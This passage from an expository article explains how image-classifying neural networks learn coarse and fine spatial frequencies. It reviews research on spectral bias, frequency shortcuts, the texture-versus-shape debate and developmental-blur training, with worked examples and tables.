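where η is the learning rate and K is a matrix with one row and one column per training image. The entry for images i and j measures how far a step that corrects the output for image j also moves the output for image i.

An eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors that K rescales without changing its shape, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue λ. Each step reduces an error with this pattern by the fraction ηλ. After t steps, the fraction left is (1 − ηλ)^t, which for small steps is very nearly

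exp(−ηλt).

Suppose a training set contains only two images, which look almost the same. A step that corrects one output by 1 unit might move the other by 0.9 units. If the images have the same label, the corrections reinforce each other and λ is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. If they have opposite labels, the corrections nearly cancel and λ is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. With η = 0.01, 200 steps reduce the error to exp(−3.8), or about 2%, of its initial value when the labels agree. When the labels differ, the same 200 steps leave exp(−0.2), or about 82%, of the error, and reducing it to 2% takes 3,800 steps.

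A function that gives near-identical images opposite labels has a high function frequency, so the example is a minimal case of spectral bias. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) recounts that Basri and colleagues proved a general version in 2019 for inputs spread evenly over a sphere. In 2020, Basri and colleagues added that learning is faster where training examples are more densely packed. In a real network, K changes during training, so the exponential formula is only approximate.

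### Function frequency and image frequency

Two imaginary classifiers for 32×32-pixel greyscale images show how far apart the two kinds of frequency can be.

A classifier can depend entirely on the finest detail in an image and still be a low-frequency function of the pixels. For example, a classifier could divide a 32×32 image into a checkerboard of single pixels, subtract the total brightness on the black squares from the total on the white squares, and choose class A if the result is positive. The checkerboard completes 16 cycles in each direction, so its spatial frequency is about 22.6 cycles per image, the highest possible at that size. A Gaussian blur with σ = 1 pixel would leave only 0.005% of the pattern's amplitude and make the classifier useless. But the score is a linear function of the pixels, so it changes at a constant rate as the image changes, which is as low a function frequency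 as a useful classifier can have.

The other classifier uses only average brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. It assigns class A below 0.05, class B from 0.05 to 0.10, class A from 0.10 to 0.15, and so on, switching 19 times in all. Average brightness has a spatial frequency of zero, so blurring the picture into a uniform grey would not affect the answer. But the function frequency is high because a slight brightening can change the class.

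Spectral bias predicts that a network will have trouble learning the brightness rule but gives no reason to expect trouble with the checkerboard rule, even though the second rule depends entirely on the finest detail. Spectral bias alone therefore does not show which image detail a model uses.

How fast a classifier learns fine detail also depends on how strong that detail is in the training images. For a linear classifier, if the waves vary independently, the eigenvalue for each wave is proportional to its average power. If a wave at 64 cycles per image has 1/256 of the power of one at 4 cycles, as it roughly does in photographs, the classifier's weight for the finer wave approaches its final value 256 times more slowly. This delay comes from the photographs and would disappear if fine waves were as strong as coarse ones. With enough training, the classifier will still learn to use a weak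 wave that predicts the label.

### Measuring function frequency in image classifiers

Measuring a classifier's function frequency directly would require a Fourier transform over all possible images, which is impractical when each image has thousands of pixel values, so Fridovich-Keil and colleagues devised two indirect tests.

The label-noise test extends a method that Rahaman and colleagues had used on a two-class version of MNIST. It softens the training labels by an amount that varies with the image X:

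S(X) = α(1 + sin(2πf(‖X‖ − m))),

where ‖X‖ is the image's L2 norm, m is the average norm, α sets the strength of the noise and f is the function frequency. When S is 0, the label stays as it is. When S is 0.5 and there are ten classes, the correct class gets a probability of 0.55 and the others get 0.05 each. A network that has learned the noise predicts the softened labels of new images better than their original labels.

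Fridovich-Keil and colleagues trained six convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with values of f up to 0.1. The networks learned slow noise almost immediately but had not learned the fastest noise after 250 passes through the data. Wider networks learned a given frequency more easily. Weight decay, which keeps parameters small, made networks learn high frequencies later.

A variant of the test combines the two kinds of frequency. The noise depends on how much of one particular wave the image contains, so the experimenters can vary the wave's spatial frequency while keeping the function frequency at 0.038. All six networks learned the noise most readily when the wave was coarse. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including the weakness of fine waves in photographs and the convolutional design. The weakness of fine waves could explain much of the effect. At a function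 frequency of 0.038, the noise completes one cycle when the wave's strength changes by about 26 units, and photographs differ far less than that in their finest waves. Noise based on those waves is therefore almost constant across the dataset, which leaves the network little to learn.

The interpolation test needs no retraining. It blends one test image into another in 50 to 100 steps, records the network's predicted probabilities at each step, and calculates what share of their variation is rapid. On CIFAR-10, this share rose during training on paths between different classes but fell on paths within a class. More training data and better data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, also widened this gap, and the gap was wider in more accurate networks. A good classifier therefore seems to change its answer sharply at the border between classes and very little elsewhere.

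On ImageNet, the gap widened during training in all ten networks tested, but the frequency within classes fell in some designs and rose in others. ResNet-50 had higher function frequencies within classes whose pictures varied more. These results complicate the simple account that a network's function frequency rises steadily everywhere. One weakness of the test is that a half-and-half blend of two photographs looks like neither, so it may produce unusual outputs.

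### Making a network smoother

Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to fit their training data with simple functions, and spectral bias is one form of it. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) found that making a CLIP model's function smoother affects its sensitivity to coarse and fine image changes unequally, which suggests that spectral bias is connected with spatial frequency in practice.

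The researchers made the models smoother in two ways. In the ResNet versions, they rounded off the sharp corner in the activation function, the operation that each neuron applies to its input. In the vision transformer, they scaled down the signals at certain points between layers. To measure sensitivity to a frequency band, they replaced that band of an image step by step with the same band of another image, leaving the other bands unchanged. They added up the changes in the model's score for the class and divided the total by the size of the change to the image.

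| Model | Setting | Sensitivity to low frequencies | Sensitivity to high frequencies | Low divided by high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Original activation | 3.28 | 2.06 | 1.59 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Smoothest activation | 3.22 | 1.33 | 2.42 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Signals scaled by 1.5 | 3.11 | 1.18 | 2.64 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Signals scaled by 0.9 | 2.55 | 0.77 | 3.31 |

In the ResNet-50, smoothing reduced high-frequency sensitivity by about a third and hardly changed low-frequency sensitivity, so the ratio of low- to high-frequency sensitivity rose. The ratio also rose in a larger ResNet, though less regularly. Chang and colleagues define simplicity bias as this ratio, so citing it as proof that simple functions favour coarse detail would be circular. The experiment is still informative because the smoothing was a separate intervention. It links the two kinds of frequency in these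 models, but the checkerboard classifier shows that the link is not mathematically necessary.

### Which image frequencies a network learns first

In *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification*, Lin, Gao and Sang (2022) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and calculated, after each pass through the training data, how strongly its loss responded to each spatial frequency band. The response was concentrated at low frequencies at first, moved through the middle frequencies to the high ones within about 20 passes, and stayed there for the remaining 180 or so. Test accuracy rose fastest in the first 15 passes, so most of the improvement came before the network's sensitivity had settled on fine detail.

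The trained network nevertheless made little use of the highest frequencies. Using a hand-designed description of edge directions, Lin and colleagues found that the ten classes still differed noticeably in high-pass-filtered images. In the network's second-to-last layer, however, the classes overlapped almost completely for the highest band. The band therefore contained class information that the network failed to extract, at least when the images contained only that band.

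To find out why, Lin and colleagues strengthened the high frequencies of CIFAR-10 images in two ways. For one version, they applied the same filters to every image, which added power but little information about the class. For the other, they used different filters for each class, so the added detail helped identify the class. They gave both versions the same target spectrum.

Early in training, the networks' sensitivity followed the spectrum of the images in much the same way whether the filters were class-specific or shared. By the end of training, the network trained with class-specific filters was 68.2% accurate when tested only on frequencies above 12 cycles per image, compared with 15.5% for shared filters and 27.2% for ordinary images. The power in a band thus influences when a network responds to it, but the band's class information determines whether the network learns to use it.

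In a further experiment, Lin and colleagues made the coarse structure of training images misleading. They combined the low frequencies of one image with the high frequencies of an image from another class and gave the result the second image's label. They then retrained the network on these combined images and tested it on ordinary images with the frequencies above or below a cutoff removed.

| Cutoff, cycles per image | Ordinary training, only below cutoff | Ordinary training, only above cutoff | Recombined training, only below cutoff | Recombined training, only above cutoff |
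|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.9% | 82.3% | 10.0% | 78.4% |
| 8 | 32.1% | 41.0% | 10.0% | 76.3% |
| 12 | 81.5% | 15.9% | 9.5% | 64.2% |
| 16 | 90.7% | 11.4% | 40.0% | 11.1% |

With a cutoff of 12, accuracy on the high frequencies rose from 15.9% to 64.2%, and accuracy on the low frequencies fell to chance. The network still responded to low frequencies first, although they no longer predicted the label. Training can therefore overcome this initial preference when the labels depend on high frequencies.

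The table also shows that "low frequencies" is too broad a description of what the ordinary network used. It kept 82.3% accuracy without waves of up to 4 cycles per image but reached only 15.9% with those waves alone, so the middle of the spectrum evidently mattered most. The last row is a severe test of fine detail because a circular cutoff at 16 leaves only the diagonal waves in the corners of a CIFAR-10 image's spectrum. As in any filtering test, the low scores may partly reflect how unfamiliar the images looked.

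### Amplitude before phase

The small network that learned to tell cotton from lace used amplitudes before phases. Ricci and colleagues distinguish this order from any preference for particular frequencies, because amplitude and phase are different properties of the same wave.

Learning from phase alone can be very slow. Ricci and colleagues analysed an artificial problem in which all waves are equally strong and two classes differ only in the phase of a single wave. The classes have the same average pixel values and the same correlations between pairs of pixels. They prove that a single artificial neuron, seeing each example once, cannot find the difference with far fewer than N³ examples, where N is the number of pixels, but can with well above N³ log²N. For a 32×32 image, N³ is about a billion.

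Networks learn from the phases of real photographs much faster than this, apparently because the waves in photographs differ in strength. Ricci and colleagues trained networks on three versions of the cotton and lace patches: the originals, a version with every amplitude set to 1, and a version in which both classes had cotton's amplitudes. Only phase could distinguish the classes in the last two versions. The networks were slow to start learning when all amplitudes were equal, but considerably faster when both classes had cotton's natural spectrum. A ResNet-18 behaved similarly on CIFAR-100 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet.

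The proposed mechanism has two stages. Strong waves dominate the input, so training first turns the neuron's weights towards all of them. The neuron then only has to search among these few waves for the one whose phase matters. In a simulation with 300 inputs and six strong waves, the weights first aligned with all six and later dropped the five uninformative ones. The N³ result is a theorem, but the mathematical argument for this speed-up is a conjecture supported by partial calculations.

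The speed-up occurs only if the informative wave is one of the strong ones. In photographs, the strong waves are mostly coarse, so a network should learn the positions of large, soft edges sooner than those of fine detail. This preference for low spatial frequencies would again come from the images.

### Frequency shortcuts

Averages over a whole dataset can hide a network's dependence on a few frequencies for one class. These frequencies are called a frequency shortcut if the network uses them instead of the object's wider appearance. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) began by looking for shortcuts in artificial images. They divided the spectrum into four bands and made four datasets, each with four classes. In every dataset, one class contained waves from a single band, and the other classes contained waves from three or four.

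A ResNet-18 learned the single-band class first in all four datasets, even when its band was the highest. Other network designs did the same. This result need not contradict spectral bias, which concerns the frequency of the learned function rather than image frequency. A rule such as "most of the power is in the top band" can be a smooth, low-frequency function of the image.

Photographs gave similar results. In a ten-class subset of ImageNet, zebra pictures have unusually strong middle and high frequencies because of the stripes, while hummingbird pictures are weak at almost every frequency. Networks learned to recognize both classes early in training.

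To find shortcuts in a trained network, Wang and colleagues removed one frequency at a time from the pictures of a class and measured how much the loss increased. They kept the 5% of frequencies with the largest effect, deleted the rest from all test pictures, and retested the network. They looked for classes where the network still recognized many of the class's own pictures but also assigned many pictures from other classes to it.

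| Network | Class | Recognized, full pictures | Recognized, 5% of frequencies | Other classes' pictures wrongly assigned, 5% of frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Zebra | 96% | 80% | 12% |
| ResNet-50 | Zebra | 94% | 16% | 5% |
| ResNet-18 | Container ship | 94% | 54% | 19% |
| VGG-16 | Container ship | 96% | 70% | 42% |
| ResNet-18, trained with altered textures | Siamese cat | 96% | 98% | 55% |

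The zebra result for ResNet-18 is strong evidence of a shortcut, because the network recognized most zebras from very little information and seldom mistook other pictures for zebras. The Siamese cat result is less clear, because the network assigned more than half of the other pictures to this class. "Siamese cat" may be the class it assigns by default to images that look strange in this way. Wang and colleagues require a high rate of false alarms, but this criterion cannot distinguish a shortcut from a default class.

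Shortcuts can involve shape as well as texture. The frequencies the network used to recognize Siamese cats were mostly low, and it had trained on pictures with replaced textures, which encourages the use of outlines. Data augmentation weakened some shortcuts and strengthened others. Larger networks also used shortcuts, although ResNet-50 avoided the zebra shortcut.

### Where shortcuts help and where they hurt

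The one-at-a-time search misses frequencies that matter only in combination, and running it for all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take an estimated 8,500 hours. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, reduced the time to about 220 hours. Their method divides the spectrum into large patches, tries hundreds of random selections of 60% of the patches, and keeps those that give the lowest loss for each class. It then divides the selections it kept into smaller patches and repeats the process. After six rounds, about 5% of the spectrum is left.

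In the ten-class subset, ResNet-18 could recognize 88% of airliners and 90% of oxen from the 5% of frequencies selected by the new method. With the frequencies from the older search, it recognized 8% and 2%. Repeated searches on CIFAR-10 selected different frequencies that produced similar-looking patterns. A shortcut is therefore better understood as a visual pattern that many sets of frequencies can represent than as one particular set.

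On the full ImageNet dataset, the number of classes with shortcuts depends heavily on the share of a class's pictures that a network must recognize from the selected frequencies. If a shortcut requires more than half, ResNet-18 has shortcuts for 22 of the 1,000 classes, ResNet-50 for 33, ViT-B for 54, and CCT, a transformer that begins with convolutional layers, for 142. If it requires more than 90%, each model has shortcuts for between one and three classes.

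One of the strongest cases is the class "window screen", where ResNet-18 recognized 66% of the full pictures and 94% of the filtered ones. Wang and colleagues interpret this as reliance on simple features that keeps the network from learning more meaningful ones. However, keeping only a few frequencies tends to produce stripes and grids, which resemble a window screen, so the network might give this answer for filtered pictures of many classes. The 2025 definition cannot rule this out because it does not count false alarms.

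Wang and colleagues then compared classes with and without shortcuts on several test sets. Shortcut classes had higher accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, on a newer set of photographs collected in the same way, and on the damaged pictures of ImageNet-C. The two groups scored about the same on black-and-white sketches. The shortcut classes did worse on ImageNet-R, a set of cartoons, paintings, toys and other renditions.

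The first three results are weak evidence that shortcuts help, since classes with a distinctive texture may just be easier to recognize. The reversal on ImageNet-R is more informative because the shortcut classes had an advantage on photographs and lost it when the texture changed, as we would expect if the networks had depended on the texture. Wang and colleagues consider frequency shortcuts a cause of texture bias, the tendency to classify by surface pattern rather than outline when the two conflict.

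The earlier study had tried to show the same harm with a specially made set of drawings, paintings and other renditions, in which horses replaced zebras. ResNet-18 assigned only 3% of the horses to the zebra class, compared with an average of 37% for the corresponding pairs of classes. However, horses and zebras are different classes, so a network that tells them apart by their stripes is working correctly. The ImageNet-R comparison avoids this problem because its pictures show the same classes as the training photographs.

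### Shortcuts at low frequencies

In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) found low-frequency shortcuts, in contrast to the high-frequency shortcut of zebra stripes. They studied tasks in which the class depends on fine, repeated patterns instead of a single object's outline, such as identifying fabrics, ground surfaces and types of tissue under a microscope. One would expect networks to use mainly high frequencies for these.

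They applied the discrete cosine transform to whole images and grouped the coefficients into diagonals, from coarse to fine. To see which frequencies a network used, they removed one diagonal at a time from the test images and measured how much accuracy fell. To see which frequencies the task required, they removed some of the diagonals from both training and test images and trained a new network.

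Networks trained on complete images depended heavily on the first few diagonals. In the ground-surface task, the coarsest diagonal alone contributed 28% of accuracy by this measure. Shrinking the images from 224 to 56 pixels wide raised its contribution to 47%, since smaller images contain less fine detail to learn from.

Retraining without the coarsest diagonals improved accuracy in the texture-driven tasks by up to 10%. For ground surfaces, ResNet-50's average accuracy over six training settings rose from 69.0% to 76.0% without the first diagonal and to 76.8% without the first four. The first diagonal contains one coefficient per colour channel, the channel's average brightness, so most of this improvement came from removing the picture's average colour. In the tissue task, accuracy rose from 84% to 88%.

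A strong feature can keep a classifier from relying on a useful weak one. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and suppose that a coarse feature equals 10y and a fine feature equals y in every training image, so both predict the label perfectly. A linear classifier with weights a and b gives the score 10ay + by. If both weights start at zero, each training step changes a ten times as much as b, and each unit of a also changes the score ten times as much. The coarse feature therefore contributes 100 times as much to the score as the fine one. When the score reaches y, the error is zero and learning stops, so the fine feature contributes only about 1% of the final score. If a change in lighting, for example, later alters the coarse feature, the classifier can fail even though the fine feature is still reliable.

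Şirin and colleagues connect their results to earlier theoretical work on this effect, which its discoverers call gradient starvation. They suggest that the coarse components mostly represent shading, camera effects and background, which are easy to learn and happen to correlate with the classes in the training images.

The differences were larger on images altered after training. Light artificial fog reduced the accuracy of ordinary networks in texture-driven tasks by as much as 70%, and retraining without coarse components improved accuracy in fog by up to 40%. Part of this improvement came from removing the fog itself, because fog mostly changes low frequencies and Şirin and colleagues removed those frequencies after adding it. The method works against fog, but the result overstates how much better the features themselves are.

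Tests with real changes of setting are more convincing. Şirin and colleagues trained networks on NICO++, a collection of everyday objects photographed against different backgrounds, and tested them on backgrounds not used in training. Removing coarse components improved accuracy by up to 8%. It also improved accuracy by up to 25% when a network trained to detect images generated by Midjourney was tested on images generated by Glide.

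The method's benefits vary by dataset and model. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by only 0.6%. On satellite and galaxy images, it fell by about 1% on ordinary test images, although average accuracy on altered ones rose by up to 3% to 7%. Vision transformers lost accuracy on fabrics when coarse components were missing. When large pretrained models were tested on ground surfaces, DINOv2 improved slightly, the newer DINOv3 stayed about the same for the first few components, and CLIP's accuracy fell sharply. The coarse components seem to contain information that some models and tasks need.

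These results are evidence against equating "high-frequency" with "brittle". In images of ground surfaces, average colour is the coarsest information, and depending on it made networks less accurate even on familiar data. The fine texture of leaves or gravel was more useful for classification. However, this advantage could shrink under blur. When Şirin and colleagues lightly blurred the images in the texture-driven tasks, ordinary networks lost little accuracy, but those retrained without coarse components sometimes lost more because they had come to depend on the detail that blur removes.

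## Texture, shape and spatial frequency

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) reported in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* that convolutional networks recognize objects mostly by texture, such as a cat's fur, while people rely mostly on shape, such as the cat's outline. This became a standard explanation of why networks fail on altered pictures. Texture is not the same as high spatial frequency, nor shape the same as low, though many writers equate them.

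### Why texture is not a frequency band

Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as an image region whose statistics are the same everywhere, and shape as the set of contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside its silhouette. For example, a single bottle has a shape, but a picture filled with bottles is a texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines texture as a pattern that repeats and shape as geometric structure that does not. Neither paper's definition of texture mentions frequency. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025), however, includes high-frequency variation in its definition of texture, so the link between texture and high frequency is partly true by definition.

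Eight bottles side by side across a 224-pixel-wide picture form a texture with a main frequency of 8 cycles per image. A Gaussian blur with σ = 2 pixels leaves about 90% of the amplitude at that frequency. The sharp outline of one large bottle contains many frequencies, and the same blur leaves less than 1% of its amplitude at 56 cycles per image. In this case, blurring preserves the texture but softens the shape.

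Edges contain relatively more fine detail than whole photographs. *The Shape of Events* analyses pictures from event cameras, which record only changes in brightness and so mostly capture edges. In these pictures, power falls by a factor of about 2.8 each time spatial frequency doubles, compared with about 5.5 in the original ImageNet photographs. Sensor noise may explain part of the difference.

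Shuffling patches of an image can also destroy shape without removing any frequencies. Burgert and colleagues divided each of 800 ImageNet pictures into a 6×6 grid and shuffled the patches. The pictures kept all their high-frequency energy, but the correlation between their brightness gradients and those of the originals fell to 0.15. A Gaussian blur of σ = 2 pixels, meant to remove texture, reduced high-frequency energy to 31% and lowered the gradient correlation to 0.58.

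### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which shape and texture belong to different classes. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as "bear" and "bicycle", and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. The textures were mostly close-ups of skin or fur for animals, and pictures of many objects of the same kind for manufactured things. Four standard convolutional networks classified all the source pictures correctly.

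A style-transfer program then combined object photographs with texture pictures. It adjusts an image until a network's activations match those for the photograph in spatial layout and those for the texture picture in overall statistics. The program made five images for each of the 256 pairings of shape and texture categories, or 1,280 in total. Geirhos and colleagues excluded the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category, leaving 1,200 for analysis.

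Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. The measure of shape bias is

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t),

where n_s counts answers that match the shape's category and n_t those that match the texture's. Suppose a network gives the shape's category for 150 of the 1,200 pictures, the texture's for 530, and some other category for 520. Its shape bias is 150/680, or 22%, and the 520 other answers have no effect on the result.

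People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Geirhos and colleagues told another group of people to ignore the shapes and choose the texture's category, but that group still showed a substantial shape bias.

Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized-ImageNet to test whether the networks' preference for texture came from their design or their training data. They repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, which shows that a network with this design does not have to prefer texture.

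They also tested networks that could combine information only within small squares of the image. With 9×9-pixel squares, such a network included the correct ImageNet class among its top five guesses 70% of the time. The same design reached only 10% on Stylized-ImageNet. Local patterns are thus enough to classify many ImageNet pictures, so ordinary training does little to make a network learn whole shapes.

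### Objections to the pictures and the score

The conclusion from this experiment that networks depend on texture is justified only if the texture source supplies nothing but texture. Burgert and colleagues point out that it also supplies colour and pieces of shape. A texture made of many clocks, for example, contains the outlines of clocks. Kim and colleagues checked this by comparing networks' accuracy on the conflict pictures with their accuracy on plain silhouettes and edge drawings. Accuracy on the supposed texture cue was correlated with accuracy on the shape drawings, which suggests that the cue contained some shape information.

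The comparison also depends on both cues being equally easy to find. Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. Burgert and colleagues argue that this favours texture in a network that pools evidence from all positions. In an additional experiment that supports this objection, Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with a texture and left the background white, and the networks' texture bias was less pronounced. They consider these pictures harder to interpret because shape and texture are less clearly separated.

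The icons showed the categories as simple silhouettes, which may have influenced the human results by encouraging people who were unsure to match outlines. The instruction to choose textures does not rule this out if the participants who received it used the same icons. The icons could only have affected people, so they cannot explain the networks' answers.

Many of the pictures are hard to recognize. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shape or texture in conflict pictures and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. When all their classes were allowed, convolutional networks gave the shape's class for 4% of the pictures and the texture's for 21%, so about three quarters of their answers matched neither. Limiting the answers to the experiment's categories raised the shape and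 texture figures to 20% and 30%.

Those figures can also support the original claim. Of the answers that matched either cue, 84% matched texture when the networks answered freely and 60% did when the choice was limited. The restriction therefore does not create the networks' preference for texture, although it makes them look better at the task.

Shape bias measures how often a model recognizes shapes relative to textures, not how well it recognizes either. Kim and colleagues give the example of one model that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures, and another that recognizes 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%. A model's shape bias can therefore rise simply because it has become worse at recognizing textures.

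Kim and colleagues propose a test that shows shape and texture in separate pictures. It uses ten categories that people recognize mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognize mainly by texture, such as strawberries. The score for each cue is the average of 1/r, where r is the position of the correct class in the model's ranking of all classes. If the correct class ranks first, second and hundredth for three pictures, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.50. On this test, texture accounted for 49% of an ordinary ResNet-50's combined score, compared with a texture preference of 77% on the conflict pictures.

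The 49% figure compares outlines of some classes with surfaces of others, so a different selection of classes could change it, and it does not show that a ResNet-50 treats the two cues equally. The separate scores are more useful. They show, for example, that adversarial training did not improve recognition of either cue in the new test, although it raised shape bias on the conflict pictures.

Even a perfectly made cue-conflict image shows only which cue a network prefers when shape and texture disagree. Burgert and colleagues distinguish this preference from reliance, since a network may classify a hybrid image by its fur rather than its outline and still need the outline to recognize an ordinary cat.

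### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues instead weaken one cue in ordinary pictures and measure how much accuracy remains. They disrupt shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the patches. A 3×3 grid breaks up the overall arrangement but leaves large parts intact, while a 6×6 grid, with patches about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up local shape. They weaken texture with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel only with neighbours of similar colour and so smooths surfaces while keeping most edges. They remove colour by converting the picture to greyscale.

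Twenty people took part, choosing from written category names instead of icons. The table shows the share of ordinary accuracy that people and networks kept.

| Observer | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
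| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy when the filter smoothed away texture, but nearly three quarters when the 6×6 shuffle broke up local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that older convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape. Modern training, which runs longer and alters the images more heavily, more than doubled ResNet-50's score on the 6×6 shuffle. CLIP's results were the closest to people's.

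These are still filtering tests, so part of each loss may come from the strangeness of the altered picture. Shuffling, for example, creates a grid of false edges. Burgert and colleagues measured the effect of these edges separately by drawing the lines of an 8×8 shuffle over otherwise intact pictures. The lines alone reduced the basic ResNet-50's score to 54%, compared with 7% for the full shuffle. ConvNeXtV2 scored 91% with the lines and 35% with the shuffle. Losing the arrangement matters in both networks, but a large part of ResNet-50's loss could be due to the lines.

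The scoring rule also affected the result. Burgert and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 50%. When they accepted the most probable category instead, the basic ResNet-50's figure for the 6×6 shuffle rose from 28% to 36%, but the order of the losses stayed the same.

The features that networks rely on also differ by type of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on everyday photographs, medical images and satellite images, and applied the same alterations to each. With everyday photographs, shuffling did the most damage. The 6×6 shuffle did more damage than texture smoothing in 88% of ImageNet classes. The exceptions included spider's web, stone wall and zebra, for which some networks also learn a frequency shortcut.

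Most of the medical networks lost a lot of accuracy in greyscale, as expected when the colour of a stain or skin lesion helps with diagnosis. The exception was chest X-rays, which have no colour to remove. Smoothing texture substantially reduced accuracy on all five satellite datasets, where classes such as farmland and housing are repeating patterns. Any general claim that networks prefer texture or shape therefore needs to specify the images.

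### Matching the strength of the alterations

Defenders of the texture claim can reply that the alterations were not equally strong. The bilateral filter left about half of the high-frequency energy, while a 6×6 shuffle severely disrupts a picture. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to compare alterations that destroy the same amount of information about the class.

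They described each picture with a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and calculated J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage from an alteration is

1 − J(altered) / J(original).

If J falls from 2.0 to 1.5, for example, the damage is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues weakened texture with Gaussian blur and distorted shape by bending the picture along a grid, which avoids the false edges that shuffling creates. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blur than from bending. They interpret this as stronger reliance on texture, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues concluded.

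The comparison depends on the accuracy of the damage scale, which uses hand-designed measurements that may miss class information a network can extract. Gaussian blur also weakens edges, so some of the loss attributed to texture could come from damaged shape. Jiang and colleagues still show that the choice and strength of the alterations can reverse the conclusion. This equally weakens the claims that networks depend mainly on shape and that they depend mainly on texture.

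### Recognizing the arrangement of parts

Visual anagrams separate a picture's overall arrangement from its local content more strictly. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. The two pictures differ locally only at the joins between pieces, so a network has to use the arrangement to recognize both.

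A network scores a point only if it classifies both pictures of a pair correctly. With nine categories, random guessing would score about 1.2% (1 in 81). Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models and found large differences between networks with similar ImageNet accuracy. A ResNet-50 scored 16.7% and an ordinary ViT-B/16 scored 23.6%, but a ViT-B/16 trained with captions using SigLIP scored 77.8%, close to human performance. Networks limited to small squares of the image scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so patterns at the joins are not enough to classify the pictures.

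Doshi and colleagues also restricted which patches could exchange information inside DINOv2, which scored 61.1%. When each patch could use only neighbours one or two patches away, the score fell sharply, especially if they applied the restriction in the middle layers. Allowing only more distant patches made little difference. The network therefore needed to compare distant parts of the picture.

Shape bias was a poor measure of this ability. Training on stylized pictures, adversarial training and a method that sets all but the most active neurons to zero each raised shape bias substantially but hardly changed the anagram score. Across all the models, the two measures had a correlation of 0.64, so each explains about 41% of the variation in the other.

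The anagrams look like paintings in black on a grey background. Such pictures are rare in ImageNet but probably more common in the huge web collections used to train SigLIP, so some of SigLIP's advantage could come from having trained on more of them. This is unlikely to explain the difference between near and distant patches in DINOv2, because both conditions used the same pictures.

### What remains of the texture claim

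When style transfer combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet usually classifies the picture by texture, while people classify it by shape. That original finding still holds, but the broader claim that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture does not. Changing the training pictures reversed the bias in the original study, and modern training greatly changed how the same architecture responds to images with shuffled patches.

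Much of the remaining dispute is about what to call a pattern a few dozen pixels wide. Burgert and colleagues call an eye or the edge of a wing local shape, but it may count as texture in an experiment that contrasts it with an object's whole outline. The results agree better when patterns are described by size. The basic ResNet-50 performed much better on the coarser shuffle than on the finer one, and it rarely recognized both pictures of an anagram. It seems to depend heavily on patterns of intermediate size and comparatively little on how they fit together. Depending on these local patterns is different from depending on the highest frequencies.

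### Training on an infant's view of the world

Human infants' vision is blurred and low in contrast, with limited colour. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitated how human vision develops by changing the training pictures over time. They used earlier studies to estimate how sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour vision develop between birth and age 25, and spread those 25 years over the network's training.

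They set the Gaussian blur from the measured sharpness of vision. For a picture of width w pixels and visual acuity x, the blur is

σ = 4 · (20/600) · w / (100x).

An acuity of 20/600 means a person must be 20 feet away to see what someone with normal vision sees from 600 feet. On a 224-pixel picture, this corresponds to a blur with σ ≈ 9 pixels, which leaves about 4% of the amplitude at 10 cycles per image. At normal adult acuity (20/20), σ is 0.3 pixels and the blur is barely noticeable.

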